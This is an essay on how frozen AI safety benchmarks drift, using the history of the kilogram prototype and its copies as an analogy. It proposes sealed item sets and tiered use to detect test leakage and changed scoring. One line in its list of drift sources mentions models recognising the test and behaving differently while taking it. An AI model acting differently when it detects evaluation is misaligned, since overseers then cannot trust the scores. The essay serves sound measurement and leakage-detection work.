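# Detecting drift in a frozen AI benchmark: lessons from the kilogram and its copies

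## What it means for a fixed standard to drift

From 1889 to 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a single platinum-iridium cylinder, about 39 millimetres in both height and diameter. This cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK), is kept in a vault outside Paris at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). It is an example of what metrologists call a reference artefact, a physical object with a property that defines or carries a unit. The kilogram was the last base unit of the metric system to depend on one. The current BIPM brochure defines it through the Planck constant, a constant of nature.

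One cylinder cannot calibrate all the world's scales, so the BIPM had copies made. Davis (2003) reports in *The SI unit of mass* that Johnson–Matthey supplied 40 more cylinders of the same alloy. Their makers adjusted each to within a milligram of the IPK. In 1889 about 30 went by lot to the member countries of the Metre Convention, the treaty that had founded the BIPM, and became national prototypes. Others stayed at the BIPM. The IPK's safe came to hold six official copies (two at first), which the BIPM very rarely uses. It routinely uses another group, the working standards, to calibrate other masses. Opening the vault takes three keys, held separately by the BIPM's director, the president of its supervising committee and the French national archives.

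The unit was passed on by comparing the IPK with some of its official copies, those copies with the national prototypes, and the national prototypes with other weights. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) describes the American part of this chain. The national prototype, K20, is used to calibrate one-kilogram stainless steel weights, which are then used to calibrate masses from one milligram to 28,000 kilograms. Using the steel weights for daily work spares the platinum prototype that handling.

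Even the BIPM seldom used the IPK. It took the cylinder out for periodic verifications, which compare prototypes again to see whether their masses have changed. Otherwise, it relied on its working standards. The kilogram as represented by those standards is called the as-maintained unit. This unit was traceable to the IPK but, as *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) points out, not identical to it.

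### A frozen safety benchmark

In AI, a benchmark is a set of test items with rules for scoring the answers. A frozen benchmark keeps both unchanged so that scores from different dates can be compared. A simple benchmark might have 1,000 harmful requests, such as "How do I make a poison?" A tester sends each request to a language model, and a second model, the AI judge, marks each answer as a refusal or not. The score is the refusal rate, the share of answers marked as refusals.

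The judge here is the scorer, the general term for whatever marks the answers, whether a program, a person or another AI. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found AI judges in 17.1% of them. Exact matching against a stored answer was more common, at 81.3%, but it doesn't work well for refusals, which can be worded in too many ways.

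Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In the example, the phenomenon is a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests wherever they come up, and the 1,000 requests are only a sample. The benchmark's keeper wants to know whether this year's model refuses more than one from three years ago, and so stores the file, records its checksum and changes nothing. Years later the checksum still matches, but a refusal rate of 82% may no longer mean what it used to.

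### An error of exactly zero

The same question is odder for the IPK, because its mass defined the kilogram. Its mass was therefore exactly one kilogram at every date, with no uncertainty. But the IPK was also a metal object standing in air, and material that settles on a metal standard adds mass. Kubarych and Abbott put this surface contamination at close to a microgram a year. Use can also cause wear, for example by scraping metal off.

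Suppose 50 micrograms vanished from the IPK overnight. By definition it would still weigh one kilogram, and everything else in the universe would have become heavier by five parts in a hundred million. A balance only compares two objects, so it gives practically the same reading whether the IPK has lost 50 micrograms or its copy has gained them. In fact, by the early 1990s most of the copies appeared about 50 micrograms heavier relative to the IPK than they had at their first calibration.

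During the verification of 1988 to 1992, the BIPM's supervising committee ruled that "the kilogram" meant the IPK's mass just after it was washed by the BIPM's own method. In effect, the committee treated dirt on the IPK as a departure from the kilogram, although under the original wording the IPK could not depart from it. An earlier standard had already given reason to worry about drift. The IPK's makers had carefully matched it to an older platinum cylinder, the Kilogramme des Archives, and in 1939 the BIPM found that the older cylinder had lost about 0.43 milligrams in 58 years. Davis asks how much it had already lost between 1799 and 1880, while it was still the standard.

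Philosophers know the puzzle from Wittgenstein's remark that the standard metre in Paris is the one thing of which nobody can say either that it is a metre long or that it is not. Müller, in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, argues that Wittgenstein did not affirm this. Maguire and Maguire (2018), in *On the Measurability of Measurement Standards*, reply to a defender of the remark by arguing that the bar owed its status as the standard to its stability, which people had worked hard to achieve. If that is right, evidence can count against a standard, and "the kilogram has drifted" is an ordinary claim about an object that has become less dependable.

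No benchmark defines harmlessness the way the IPK defined the kilogram, though a company comes close to treating one that way if it requires a 95% refusal rate on a single file before releasing a model. In both cases, determining which object has drifted requires an anchor, which is something outside the standard and its copies against which all of them can be checked.

### Defining benchmark drift

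Metrology has a standard term for an instrument that goes off. In JCGM's *instrumental drift*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, the term covers a change over time in an instrument's reading that comes from changes in the instrument. A note adds that the quantity under measurement has not changed, and nor has any recognised outside influence. For a benchmark, drift is a change over time in the score to expect from a system whose tested property is the same:

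d(t) = E[score | same property, time t] − E[score | same property, time 0]

E is the expected score, the average over many runs, and time 0 is the date of freezing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a general model of measurement, z = g(q, s, e) + ε, where the reading z depends on the quantity q, the state of the instrument s and the environment e, plus an error ε. In benchmark drift, q stays fixed while both s and e can change. This definition is broader than the metrologists', and needs to be, because most of what can go wrong with a stored file happens outside the file.

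In an invented example, a model refuses 800 of the 1,000 requests. The judge recognises 95% of refusals and mistakes 10% of compliant answers for refusals, so the expected score is 760 plus 20 marks, or 78.0%. A year later, the company behind the judge swaps in a new version that still recognises 95% of refusals but mistakes 30% of compliant answers for refusals, perhaps those that open with a stern warning. The expected score for the same answers is now 760 plus 60 marks, or 82.0%, so d(t) is +4.0 percentage points. Chance alone gives a single run a standard error of at most about 1.3 points.

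Now suppose the old judge is still in use, but 200 of the requests have leaked into the training data of a newer model, which has learned to refuse all of them. It refuses 80% of other harmful requests, as its predecessor did. It will therefore refuse 840 of the 1,000 requests and score 81.4%, a drift of +3.4 points. With both the leak and the lenient judge, the score is 84.6%. The combined drift is slightly less than the sum of the two separate shifts, because the newer model gives fewer compliant answers for the judge to misread. Changes can also cancel each other out. If the judge had instead become slightly worse at recognising refusals, catching 91% of them rather than 95%, it would have offset the leak, and the newer model would have scored the original 78%. In all these cases, the benchmark file is byte-for-byte unchanged.

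*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) documents a real shift of this kind among people voting on pairs of frozen models. For 17 of the 18 models with enough votes, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose significantly, with an average trend of 1.40 points a month. Since the models had not changed and nearly all of them showed the rise, the results suggest that the raters became stricter.

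Benchmark drift has four main sources:

- Test leakage: items or their answers reach a model's training data, and the model then does well on those items in particular.
- Wear: developers use the scores to choose and tune their models, and over many rounds this favours whatever raises the score, with or without the property behind it.
- Changed scoring: the judge, its instructions or the software around it changes, and the same answers earn different marks.
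- A changed relation between the test and what it stands for: people start to phrase harmful requests differently, for example, or models come to recognise the test and behave differently when they take it.

A benchmark's keeper can hold the measured property constant by storing a model with unchanging weights, called a check model, and re-running it at intervals. This tests the measuring set-up, but it will not reveal whether the benchmark has leaked into the training data of newer models, because the check model's own training is over.

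Other papers use "drift" differently. *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses it for a model's answer flipping between right and wrong when someone rewords the question, which involves no passage of time. *The Moving Target* (2026) uses it for the difference in score between one generation of a chat model and the next, which averaged 8.00 points over 40 such steps. In that case, the model being tested has changed. The "Dataset Drift Score" in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) comes closer. It is the share of a benchmark's time-sensitive questions whose stored answers no longer match the facts, and it ranged from 24% to 64% across five well-known factual benchmarks. A model with up-to-date knowledge is marked wrong when it answers such questions correctly.

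### What corresponds to what

The pairings below are inferences from the comparison, not an established scheme in AI testing.

| Kilogram | Benchmark | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact: the IPK | The frozen benchmark, items and scoring rules | The cylinder can change; the file cannot |
| Official copy | Sealed copy: a second item set from the same recipe, unpublished and rarely run | The sealed copy contains different items |
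| Balance | The scorer, with the prompts and software for a run | A balance compares two objects; a scorer marks one answer at a time |
| Weighing | One run of a model through the items | The model takes the place of the second mass |
| Cleaning | Removing leaked or faulty items | A washed cylinder is the same object; a shortened test is a different test |

The sealed copy in the second row can give a different result from the original because its items are different and few people have seen them. An exact duplicate of the file would be useless as a check, since anyone who had seen the original items would have seen the duplicate's too, and the two would always give the same result. Some changes will still affect scores on the original and the sealed copy equally. For example, a more lenient judge marks both more generously. This is shared drift, and comparing the original with its copies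 does not reveal it.

The kilogram and a benchmark differ mainly in where the change takes place. The metal itself changes as it picks up dirt and loses material, and a good enough vault slows both. A benchmark's measurement can change even if its file is stored perfectly, because the models, scorers and world around it change. Inspecting the file therefore reveals very little about whether the benchmark has drifted.

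### The case for an AI metrology

Several researchers have argued that AI testing should borrow from metrology. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) observe that other sciences report a mass together with the precision of the balance, whereas AI researchers routinely compare two systems on a benchmark without asking whether the benchmark is precise enough to distinguish them. They propose that benchmarks be documented as instruments are, with their procedure, repeatability (the spread of results when conditions stay the same), reproducibility (the spread when raters, place or date change) and resolution (the smallest difference the test can detect). On their account, changing the guidelines for raters creates a new instrument.

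They tried this on WS353, a set of 353 word pairs from 2002 that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. More than 1,500 papers had cited it. Four published systems scored between 0.739 and 0.841 on it, but the differences were not significant once Welty and colleagues accounted for disagreement among raters. They then collected new ratings under the original guidelines. "King" and "cabbage" stayed at 0.23, but "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. A benchmark with frozen ratings would still use 6.73 as the correct answer. The top system's score fell from 0.841 to 0.748 and 0.670 against two new sets of ratings, even though its predictions had not changed. The order of the four systems stayed the same. The new raters were different people, so the passage of time is not the only possible cause, but many of the largest shifts involved named people and things, some of which had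 faded from public view.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) is broader and more abstract. Perrier describes current evaluation as a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices" and outlines a formal theory with three foundations. The first is the representational theory of measurement, which sets out when numbers can represent a relation such as "at least as capable as". The others are measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability, and metrology combined with psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. The theory would apply to a stack of five layers, from the bottom up: chips and power supply, system software, the model, its behaviour, and emergent properties such as alignment with human values. An engineer can read energy use off a calibrated meter but has to infer a trait like harmlessness from patterns of behaviour. In these terms,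 a refusal rate is an indication, and the tendency behind it is the outcome to be inferred.

Perrier proposes a programme and reports no experiments. One obstacle it lists that bears directly on drift is that traditional measurement assumes a property stays fairly stable while someone measures it, whereas AI systems can keep learning. The formula for d(t) has the same weakness, because it refers to the "same property". Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions in the benchmarks they reviewed were contested, including that of "harmlessness". People who disagree about what a property is may also disagree about whether it has stayed the same.

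In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call for a separate profession of "model metrology", much as microscope-making became a trade apart from biology. Its members would build tests that generate fresh items for a particular use, rather than rely on fixed datasets, which models easily memorise. This is a good way to address leakage, but it is less helpful to a keeper who needs to compare this year's score with an old one. The keeper would then have to check the generator for drift by showing that it still produces equally hard items.

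*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) observes that conventional evaluation treats benchmarks as "static and immutable measurement tools". It also notes that existing studies check individual aspects of a benchmark but lack a unified framework for tracking it as models advance.

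## What repeated weighing of the kilogram and its copies found

To tell whether a copy has changed, metrologists need its starting value. Staff determined the values of the first 40 copies between 1882 and 1889. As Girard (1990) recounts in *The washing and cleaning of kilogram prototypes at the BIPM*, they compared the copies with one another in many combinations and then compared each with the IPK. The certificates gave every mass a "probable error" of two micrograms (µg, billionths of a kilogram), which Davis converts to a standard uncertainty of 3 µg. This figure covers only the scatter of repeated weighings, which metrologists of the time calculated carefully. They generally left out errors that repetition does not reveal, such as those from dirt that a wash had missed.

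### Three verifications in a century

Ten years after handing out the national prototypes, the BIPM invited their owners to send them back for checking. Between 1899 and 1911 it weighed 25 prototypes, one of them an official copy, without taking the IPK out of its vault. Instead, staff used the average mass of a group of prototypes whose 1889 values still agreed with one another as the reference. They issued a new certificate only if a mass had changed by more than 50 µg. One prototype was so damaged that it fell outside the one-milligram tolerance. Of the others, only two had changed by as much as 50 µg. The final uncertainty was about 10 µg.

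This was a good way to find a damaged cylinder, but it could not detect a change in the IPK, which nobody had weighed, or a change common to the whole reference group. Charles-Édouard Guillaume of the BIPM nevertheless extrapolated from the results in 1927 and concluded that the kilogram would be stable to one part in a hundred million, or 10 µg, for 10,000 years.

In 1939 the BIPM took out the IPK for the first time since 1888 and began comparing it with its six official copies. The unexpected results prompted the first written suggestion that the IPK might have lost some tens of micrograms. The war then stopped the work, and staff used the interruption to reconsider how they cleaned the cylinders. In the 1880s their predecessors had washed them in alcohol and water vapour, but the BIPM had later dropped this step, for reasons Girard could not trace. By 1939 staff were only wiping the metal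 with chamois leather soaked in solvents. They now added a steam wash, and in 1946 they cleaned every cylinder this way before weighing it. They did not measure how much mass the cleaning removed.

After the 1946 weighings, it was less clear that the IPK had lost mass. Bonhoure, who wrote up the campaign, still thought a loss was possible. He wondered whether the IPK had aged differently because it was kept under three glass bells, while the copies had two, and was at first stored in a partial vacuum. The check of the national prototypes continued until 1954. Four of the prototypes certified in 1889 seemed to have gained more than 30 µg for no apparent reason. Neither the new certificates nor the written reports stated an uncertainty, so we can't tell from them whether 30 µg was a large change.

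The third verification, from 1988 to 1992, was much better. Balances now had a standard deviation of about 1 µg for a single comparison, against roughly 6 µg in the 1880s. All 34 countries with a platinum-iridium prototype sent one in. The BIPM's *Report of the 5th Meeting* (1993), which contains the full results, describes how staff compared the IPK with its copies at the start, middle and end. In between, they used two official copies, No. 32 and No. 8(41), to carry its value to the national prototypes. (The odd name of No. 8(41) comes from an engraver's mistake.)

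Those two copies lost mass during the three years. Staff tried several models of the loss and chose one in which each copy's mass changed in proportion to its use. They compared the model's predictions with values from smaller sets of weighings. The 13 differences had a standard deviation of 2.3 µg, which became the standard uncertainty for each national prototype. The scatter of the weighings alone would have given an uncertainty of 0.35 to 0.65 µg. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the standards used to transfer the value, and very little from the balance.

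The table gives each official copy's mass relative to the IPK, in micrograms above or below one kilogram. Drift would appear as a change along a row. The offsets themselves do not matter, since the makers aimed only to come within a milligram.

| Official copy | 1889 | 1946 | 1989–92 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | +127 | +98 | +135 | +134 |
| No. 7 | −530 | −499 | −481 | −478 |
| No. 8(41) | +260 | +300 | +321 | +321 |
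| No. 32 | +70 | +107 | +139 | +133 |
| No. 43 | – | +306 | +330 | +330 |
| No. 47 | – | +405 | +403 | +401 |

By the third verification, three of the four copies with an 1889 value had gained between 49 and 69 µg relative to the IPK, the famous divergence of about 50 µg in a century. The fourth, K1, had gained only 8 µg. Among the other prototypes in the campaign, Davis reports that 22 out of 27 had become heavier relative to the IPK since their first calibration. Two of the five that had become lighter were obviously damaged.

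### The 2014 comparison

The BIPM next used the IPK in December 2013, at the start of a campaign that ran through 2014 and was meant to give laboratories a fresh link to it before the kilogram's redefinition. Staff cleaned the IPK and its official copies, which took a similar amount of dirt off each, and compared them as follows:

1. They loaded six cylinders into an automatic balance in an airtight case. For each pair, the balance weighed the two cylinders alternately, in the order ABABABA, so that a slow, steady drift in the balance itself would cancel out. This gave one mass difference.
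2. Six cylinders form 15 pairs. Staff measured all 15 differences twice, moved every cylinder along by one position, and measured them all twice more. A full set therefore contained 60 differences.
3. They had more than six cylinders to compare, so they put the same two working standards, No. 650 and No. 91, into every set as a link. Nobody cleaned these two during the campaign. Checks against two other standards, left unused in the meantime, showed that the linking pair had moved by no more than 0.5 µg between December 2013 and July 2014.
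4. In the calculation, they treated a cylinder before cleaning and the same cylinder after cleaning as two objects with separate masses. The difference between them was the mass that the cleaning had removed.
5. All the sets together gave 840 equations, which staff solved by least squares. This method looks for the masses that make the squared gaps between calculated and measured differences add up to the smallest possible total.

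The 840 equations were not enough to determine the masses, so staff had to add the condition that the IPK weighed exactly one kilogram after its second cleaning and washing.

### Why differences leave the level open

An invented example with three cylinders shows why. Suppose A, B and C had exactly the same mass when new. Decades later, a balance gives these differences in micrograms:

B − A = 50
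C − B = 1
C − A = 54

The readings are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that C − A is 51. Least squares spreads the mismatch of 3 µg evenly and settles on differences of 51, 2 and 53. The third weighing was therefore worth making, since it exposed an error in the weighings and helped to reduce it. But it contributed nothing on how much any one cylinder had changed. All of these histories fit the readings equally well:

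| What happened | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the copies gained | 0 | +51 | +53 |
| A lost mass | −51 | 0 | +2 |
| A lost and the copies gained | −25 | +26 | +28 |
| All three gained | +100 | +151 | +153 |

Adding the same amount to all three changes leaves the differences between them unchanged. The squared gaps add up to 3 in each row, so a laboratory cannot use least squares to choose between the rows. Adding more cylinders does not help. However many pairs a laboratory weighs, *n* cylinders give only *n* − 1 independent differences, which always leaves the common level unknown.

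Setting the change in A to zero selects the first row. If A is the IPK, the old definition of the kilogram required this choice. The convention gave every laboratory the same unique set of masses, but it did not show what had happened to the metal. When a metrologist of the time wrote that a copy had "gained 50 µg", the figure already depended on this convention.

By the same reasoning, a widening gap between scores on a benchmark and on its sealed copies would not, on its own, show which had shifted. A keeper who defines the original as correct is making the choice in the first row.

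### The divergence fails to continue

If the drift of 50 µg a century had continued, the official copies would have gained about another 10 µg relative to the IPK between 1991 and 2014. They changed by an average of −1 µg, with a standard deviation of 3 µg. In presenting the results, Stock concluded that the long-term drift between the copies and the IPK was "not confirmed". Prototype No. 34, which belongs to the French Academy of Sciences and had spent those years unused in Paris, was also within 1 µg of its earlier value.

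Measurement error probably did not hide a continuing drift. Allowing roughly 2.3 µg of uncertainty for the earlier values and 3 µg for the later ones gives an uncertainty of about 3.8 µg in the change, even on the pessimistic assumption that every copy shares the same error. The shortfall of 11 µg is nearly three times as large. The campaign's big surprise, an error of 35 µg, was in the working standards, not the official copies.

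In 2014, copies No. 7, No. 8(41) and No. 32 were still 52 to 63 µg heavier relative to the IPK than in 1889, but the assumption that they would keep getting heavier at the same rate had proved wrong.

### What three points could support

That assumption had little evidence behind it. Before 2014, four official copies had three data points each and the other two had only two. A straight line fits any two points, so testing it takes at least a third. No. 32 gained 37 µg in the 57 years to 1946 and 32 µg in the next 45 or so, which is close to a constant rate. K1, however, lost 29 µg and then gained 37 µg, so a line from its first point to its last would make it look almost perfectly stable despite both changes.

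Three points are also too few to distinguish a steady drift from a few sudden shifts. A copy might have gained 30 µg in a single year between the wars and another 20 µg in the 1960s, and the graph would look the same. Davis thought the trend "suspicious" and noted that the uncertainty of the points before 1989 was hard to assess. The BIPM's report on the third verification also cautions that wear, contamination that cleaning does not remove, and processes not yet understood may all have influenced the rates.

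The agreement among the copies was also weaker evidence than it looked, because every value in a column of the table depends on the state of one object, the IPK, at that date. If the IPK had carried an extra 20 µg of dirt in 1889, that single error would have made all the copies appear 20 µg too light that year and seem to gain 20 µg by the next clean weighing.

The changes in cleaning make this a serious possibility. Staff prepared the cylinders differently in the 1880s, 1939 and 1946, and did not measure how much mass cleaning removed from the IPK until the third verification. The third verification and the 2014 campaign were the first two in which the BIPM used the same procedure and measured its effect, and the divergence disappeared between them.

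But cleaning may not explain the whole divergence. Prototype No. 34 gained 27 µg relative to the IPK between 1950 and 1992, after the BIPM had brought back the steam wash. It had hardly been used, apart from some special comparisons in 1961, and it spent the last three decades sealed in its travelling case. The BIPM's report calls the gain significant and certain. The IPK was also idle for most of that time, so wear from weighing doesn't obviously explain the gain.

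Someone maintaining a benchmark with three dated comparisons would be in no better position than the people who weighed the kilogram, especially if the scorer or the prompts had changed between comparisons. This is an inference from the kilogram record, but it requires little more than arithmetic.

### Did the IPK lose mass, or did the copies gain it?

The simplest explanation is that the IPK lost about 50 µg. Most of its dozens of copies had gained mass relative to it, although they were kept in different countries and handled by different people. A change in the IPK alone would explain this; otherwise, many separate cylinders would have had to gain mass together. An earlier standard, the Kilogramme des Archives, had lost much more mass, though it was made of forged platinum rather than the later alloy.

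But the weighings show that a loss by the IPK cannot be the whole explanation. If the IPK alone had changed, every copy would have appeared to gain the same amount over the same period. Instead, No. 32 gained 61 µg relative to K1 between 1889 and the third verification. The IPK's mass cancels out when one copy's value is subtracted from the other's, so at least one of the two copies must itself have changed by 30 µg or more.

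The national prototypes show a similar split. In the BIPM's figures, the nine prototypes numbered 44 to 55 gained an average of about 35 µg between the second and third verifications. Fourteen from the original batch, excluding the damaged ones and No. 23, which had behaved oddly since 1948, gained an average of about 15 µg over roughly the same period. A change in the IPK would have added the same amount to both averages, so the 20 µg gap must come from the copies.

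At the 1993 meeting, a delegate from the American standards institute pointed out that K1 was made at about the same time as the IPK and had changed very little relative to it. The manufacturing method changed later, and he suggested that the oldest cylinders might contain more gas. If so, the IPK and K1 might both have been slowly losing gas while the later copies were not. The later copies could equally have gained something that the two older cylinders had not. K1's fall and later rise don't fit either explanation particularly well.

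When the leader of the campaign was asked at the same meeting to explain the changes, he or she replied that the observed values were relative and that the absolute changes were unknown. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, took the same position. Its *Monitoring the stability of the international prototype of the kilogram* (1993) refers to the "fundamental impossibility of drawing definite conclusions" about the long-term stability of the IPK and its copies. It recommends that laboratories develop independent ways of checking them.

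### The mercury explanation

In 2003, Davis knew of no plausible mechanism that would make the copies steadily gain mass or the IPK steadily lose it. The best-developed candidate is mercury, which older laboratories used in thermometers and barometers, and which evaporates when one breaks. Mercury is difficult to clean off platinum, so it would still add to a prototype's mass after a wash that had removed ordinary dirt.

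In *Stability of reference masses III*, Cumpson and Seah (1994) of Britain's National Physical Laboratory exposed platinum-iridium on a quartz crystal to mercury vapour. The crystal could detect the equivalent of less than 0.1 µg on a prototype. A layer of mercury one atom thick formed quickly, then diffused into the metal, leaving room on the surface for more. Uptake grew with the square root of time and did not level off. They estimated from the texture of polished surfaces that it could continue for 10 to 600 years.

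Old weights do contain mercury. *Stability of reference masses* (2013) reports it on all six 19th-century platinum standards examined. One, from around 1830, had the equivalent of about 250 µg on a kilogram prototype. *Stability of Reference Masses VIII* (Cumpson, Li and Sano, 2017) reports the equivalent of about 70 µg on another old platinum weight, measured by X-ray fluorescence, which reaches below the surface.

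This evidence makes mercury a credible source of extra mass, but it comes from laboratory samples and other platinum weights, not from the IPK or its official copies. The timing also fits only partly. If a difference in uptake had grown with the square root of time since 1889 and reached 50 µg by 1992, it would have grown by about 37 µg by 1946, 13 µg over the next 46 years and 5 µg between 1992 and 2014. The four copies with complete records changed by an average of about 20, 27 and −1 µg over those periods. The slowdown after 1992 fits the mercury explanation fairly well, but the larger gain in the second period does not. Broken instruments could have made the exposure irregular, and then the gains would not follow a smooth curve.

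Mercury would also have to affect the copies more than the IPK, which has been kept in the same vault as six of them. The mass each prototype gained could be much larger than the divergence between them. *Removal of mercury contamination on primary mass standards by hydrogen plasma* reports a gain equivalent to 20 to 26 µg within hours of exposure, and infers from an old platinum standard that a further 1.3 µg accumulated each year on average. At that rate a prototype would gain about 130 µg in a century. If the IPK had gained 130 µg and a copy 180 µg, comparing them would have shown the observed divergence of 50 µg even though the IPK had also become heavier.

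## Making the copies and limiting how often each is used

The weighings revealed a divergence only because most of the copies were as old as the certificates. A cylinder made in 1990 could have matched the IPK to the microgram, but comparing the two would not have shown any change over the previous century.

A benchmark's keeper therefore needs to make the sealed copies before publication. The process for creating the questions may also be impossible to repeat later. For example, when Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, they filtered out questions that leading models of the day could answer. Anyone who wanted more questions of the same kind in 2030 would need those old models to still be running, and would need writers who had not been influenced by the published set. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to hold some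 items back from the start.

### The BIPM's tiers of use

The BIPM attributed the changes in its working standards since 1992 to wear, and in 2015 it changed how it used them. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) describes the new scheme, which reduced the total number of weighings and spread them very unevenly among the standards.

| Tier | Cylinders | Planned use |
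|---|---|---|
| Official copies | Two of the six | Once in 10 years |
| Exceptional use | Nos. 25, 73 and 91 | Once every 5 years, after cleaning and washing |
| Limited use | Nos. 9, 31 and 650 | Once a year |
| Current use | Nos. 42′, 63, 77, 88, 97 and 103 | 4 to 10 times a year |

Staff calibrate the current-use standards against the limited-use ones every year, and the limited-use standards against the exceptional-use ones every five years. Within each year, they also use less-used standards to check more-used ones. National prototypes arrive for calibration in two batches, and staff weigh each batch against only two of the six current-use standards. They assume that the average mass of the other four has not changed, and use those four as a reference for the two in use.

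The cylinders are allowed to change, but Stock and Davidson (2020) explain in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* that the unit the standards maintain must stay stable. If staff detect that a standard has lost 3 µg, they lower its recorded value by 3 µg and keep using it.

An invented example shows what unequal use can reveal. Suppose each use scrapes 0.2 µg off a cylinder, and the air deposits 9 µg of dirt on every cylinder over five years. A current-use standard goes out ten times a year, a limited-use standard once a year, and an exceptional-use standard not at all until the five years are up. Their masses change as follows, in micrograms:

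| | Current use | Limited use | Exceptional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear only | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| Wear and dirt, nothing washed | −1 | +8 | +9 |
| Wear and dirt, exceptional-use standards washed | −1 | +8 | 0 |

The gaps between the columns are the same in the first two rows, so comparing the tiers reveals the wear in both cases but not the dirt. Washing the exceptional-use standards reveals the dirt, because the limited-use standards then look 8 µg too heavy. However, the current-use standards then look almost unchanged, because 9 µg of dirt nearly offsets 10 µg of wear. To separate the two effects, staff need to compare the tiers both before and after the wash.

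Similarly, BIPM staff could not detect surface contamination common to the limited-use and current-use standards between 2014 and 2018, because nobody washed either set. They raised the stated uncertainty each year to allow for this. In 2019 they compared the other working standards with the exceptional-use standards, before and after washing the exceptional-use ones. The comparison with the washed cylinders showed that the other working standards had accumulated about 9 µg of contamination, with an uncertainty of about 4 µg. Staff needed the wash as well as the five years of rest, because air still reaches an unused cylinder.

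Nine micrograms in five years is 1.8 µg a year, and the BIPM decided to raise the recorded values of the limited-use standards by that amount each year. In February 2021 it also sent its calibration customers estimated corrections for past years, rising from 1.8 µg for 2015 to 7.2 µg for 2018. A national prototype calibrated in 2018 had therefore received a value about 7 µg too low. These corrections assume that the dirt built up at a constant rate, which cannot be tested with a single measurement at the end of five years.

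### Four tiers for 5,000 items

A benchmark's keeper could copy the scheme with four sets of items: a public set that anyone can run at any time, one used yearly, one used every five years, and one that nobody opens. This is an inference from the BIPM's practice. None of the benchmarks discussed below has a published schedule like it.

Suppose the keeper has 5,000 harmful requests and expects models to refuse about 80% of them. The gap between a model's scores on two sets, of *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, has a standard error of

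√(0.16/*n*₁ + 0.16/*n*₂)

where 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2. It is tempting to publish nearly everything, but the smaller set limits the precision. With 4,400 public items and three sealed sets of 200, the standard error of the gap between the public set and a sealed one is 2.9 percentage points. With 2,000 public items and three sealed sets of 1,000, it falls to 1.5 points. That is close to the best possible, since the formula reaches its minimum at about 1,830 public items.

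| Set | Items | Compare with | Gap needed | What the gap may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2,000 | – | – | – |
| Yearly | 1,000 | Public | 3.0 points | Public items have leaked, or developers have tuned models to them |
| Five-yearly | 1,000 | Yearly | 3.5 points | Yearly testing has exposed the yearly items |
| Unopened | 1,000 | Five-yearly | 3.5 points | Even rare testing has exposed items |

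The "gap needed" is one that chance alone would exceed in one comparison out of 20. If a fifth of the public items leaked, as in the earlier example, a newer model's refusal rate on those items would rise by four points, and the keeper would probably detect the difference using the yearly set. If only a twentieth leaked, the rate would rise by one point and the keeper would most likely miss it.

Benchmark items differ from copies of the kilogram in two ways. A weighing removes at most a trace of metal, whereas a single run on a company's servers can disclose all 1,000 items. The keeper should therefore count disclosures rather than years, because a "yearly" test of ten models from five companies shows the items to five companies. Also, washing can clean a kilogram, but nothing can make a leaked item secret again, so the keeper can use the unopened set only once. Splitting it into two halves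 of 500 would allow two uses, but the score gap from the public set needed to indicate drift would then be 3.9 points.

Comparing the tiers also reveals only changes that depend on how often each set is used. If the writers took their requests from an online forum and developers later added that forum to their training data, the leak would affect all four sets equally, however rarely the keeper ran them. Air dirtied the kilogram cylinders in much the same way, whether or not they were used.

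### Three ways of making a copy

The safest method is to write all the items first and then divide them at random. A random draw favours neither set in difficulty, topic, wording or any other trait, including those nobody has thought to measure. The expected scores on the two sets are therefore equal for every model, including future ones. The keeper doesn't need a trial run to establish this, so the method is especially suitable for a set that nobody is supposed to open. Chance will still leave some difference in difficulty, which the keeper can reduce by dividing each category of request at random separately.

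Random division is unreliable if the pool contains near-duplicates. If a writer has produced ten versions of one request and the draw splits them between the public and sealed sets, a model that has learned the public versions will also do well on the sealed ones. The keeper should group near-duplicates and draw whole groups at random.

New items written later from the same recipe cannot have leaked before they were written, but how closely they match the originals depends on how tightly the recipe controls what writers produce. In 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the makers used whatever datasets were easy to get, which leaves later writers with little guidance. Even with good instructions, new writers have different habits and work in a different year. If a model then does worse on the new items, the old ones may have leaked or the new ones may be harder.

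Matching difficulty is hard even for an organisation that makes both sets itself. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks built from abstract puzzles. Its *ARC Prize Verified* reports that the public tasks were easier than the hidden ones in the first version, about as hard in the second, and harder in the third. When the foundation verifies a submission, it accepts differences between the public and hidden scores of up to 10, 3 and 15 points for the three versions. A keeper who allowed a 15-point difference would miss every leak in the 5,000-item example.

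Paraphrases of the original items are useful for finding out whether a model has memorised exact wording, but they are a poor substitute for a sealed copy. Each paraphrase asks for the same thing as its original, so the keeper can compare the two sets item by item, and most differences in difficulty cancel out. However, the comparison can mislead in both directions. A model that has learned to refuse "How do I make a poison?" from leaked data will probably also refuse a reworded version, so the keeper will see no gap despite the leak. Models are also sensitive to small changes in wording, as Bean and colleagues note, so a gap can appear without any leak.

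### How benchmark keepers hold items back

The closest match to the BIPM's tiers is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice the number of prompts required, and the consortium split them into a public practice test and a hidden official one. Each test has 12,000 prompts per language.

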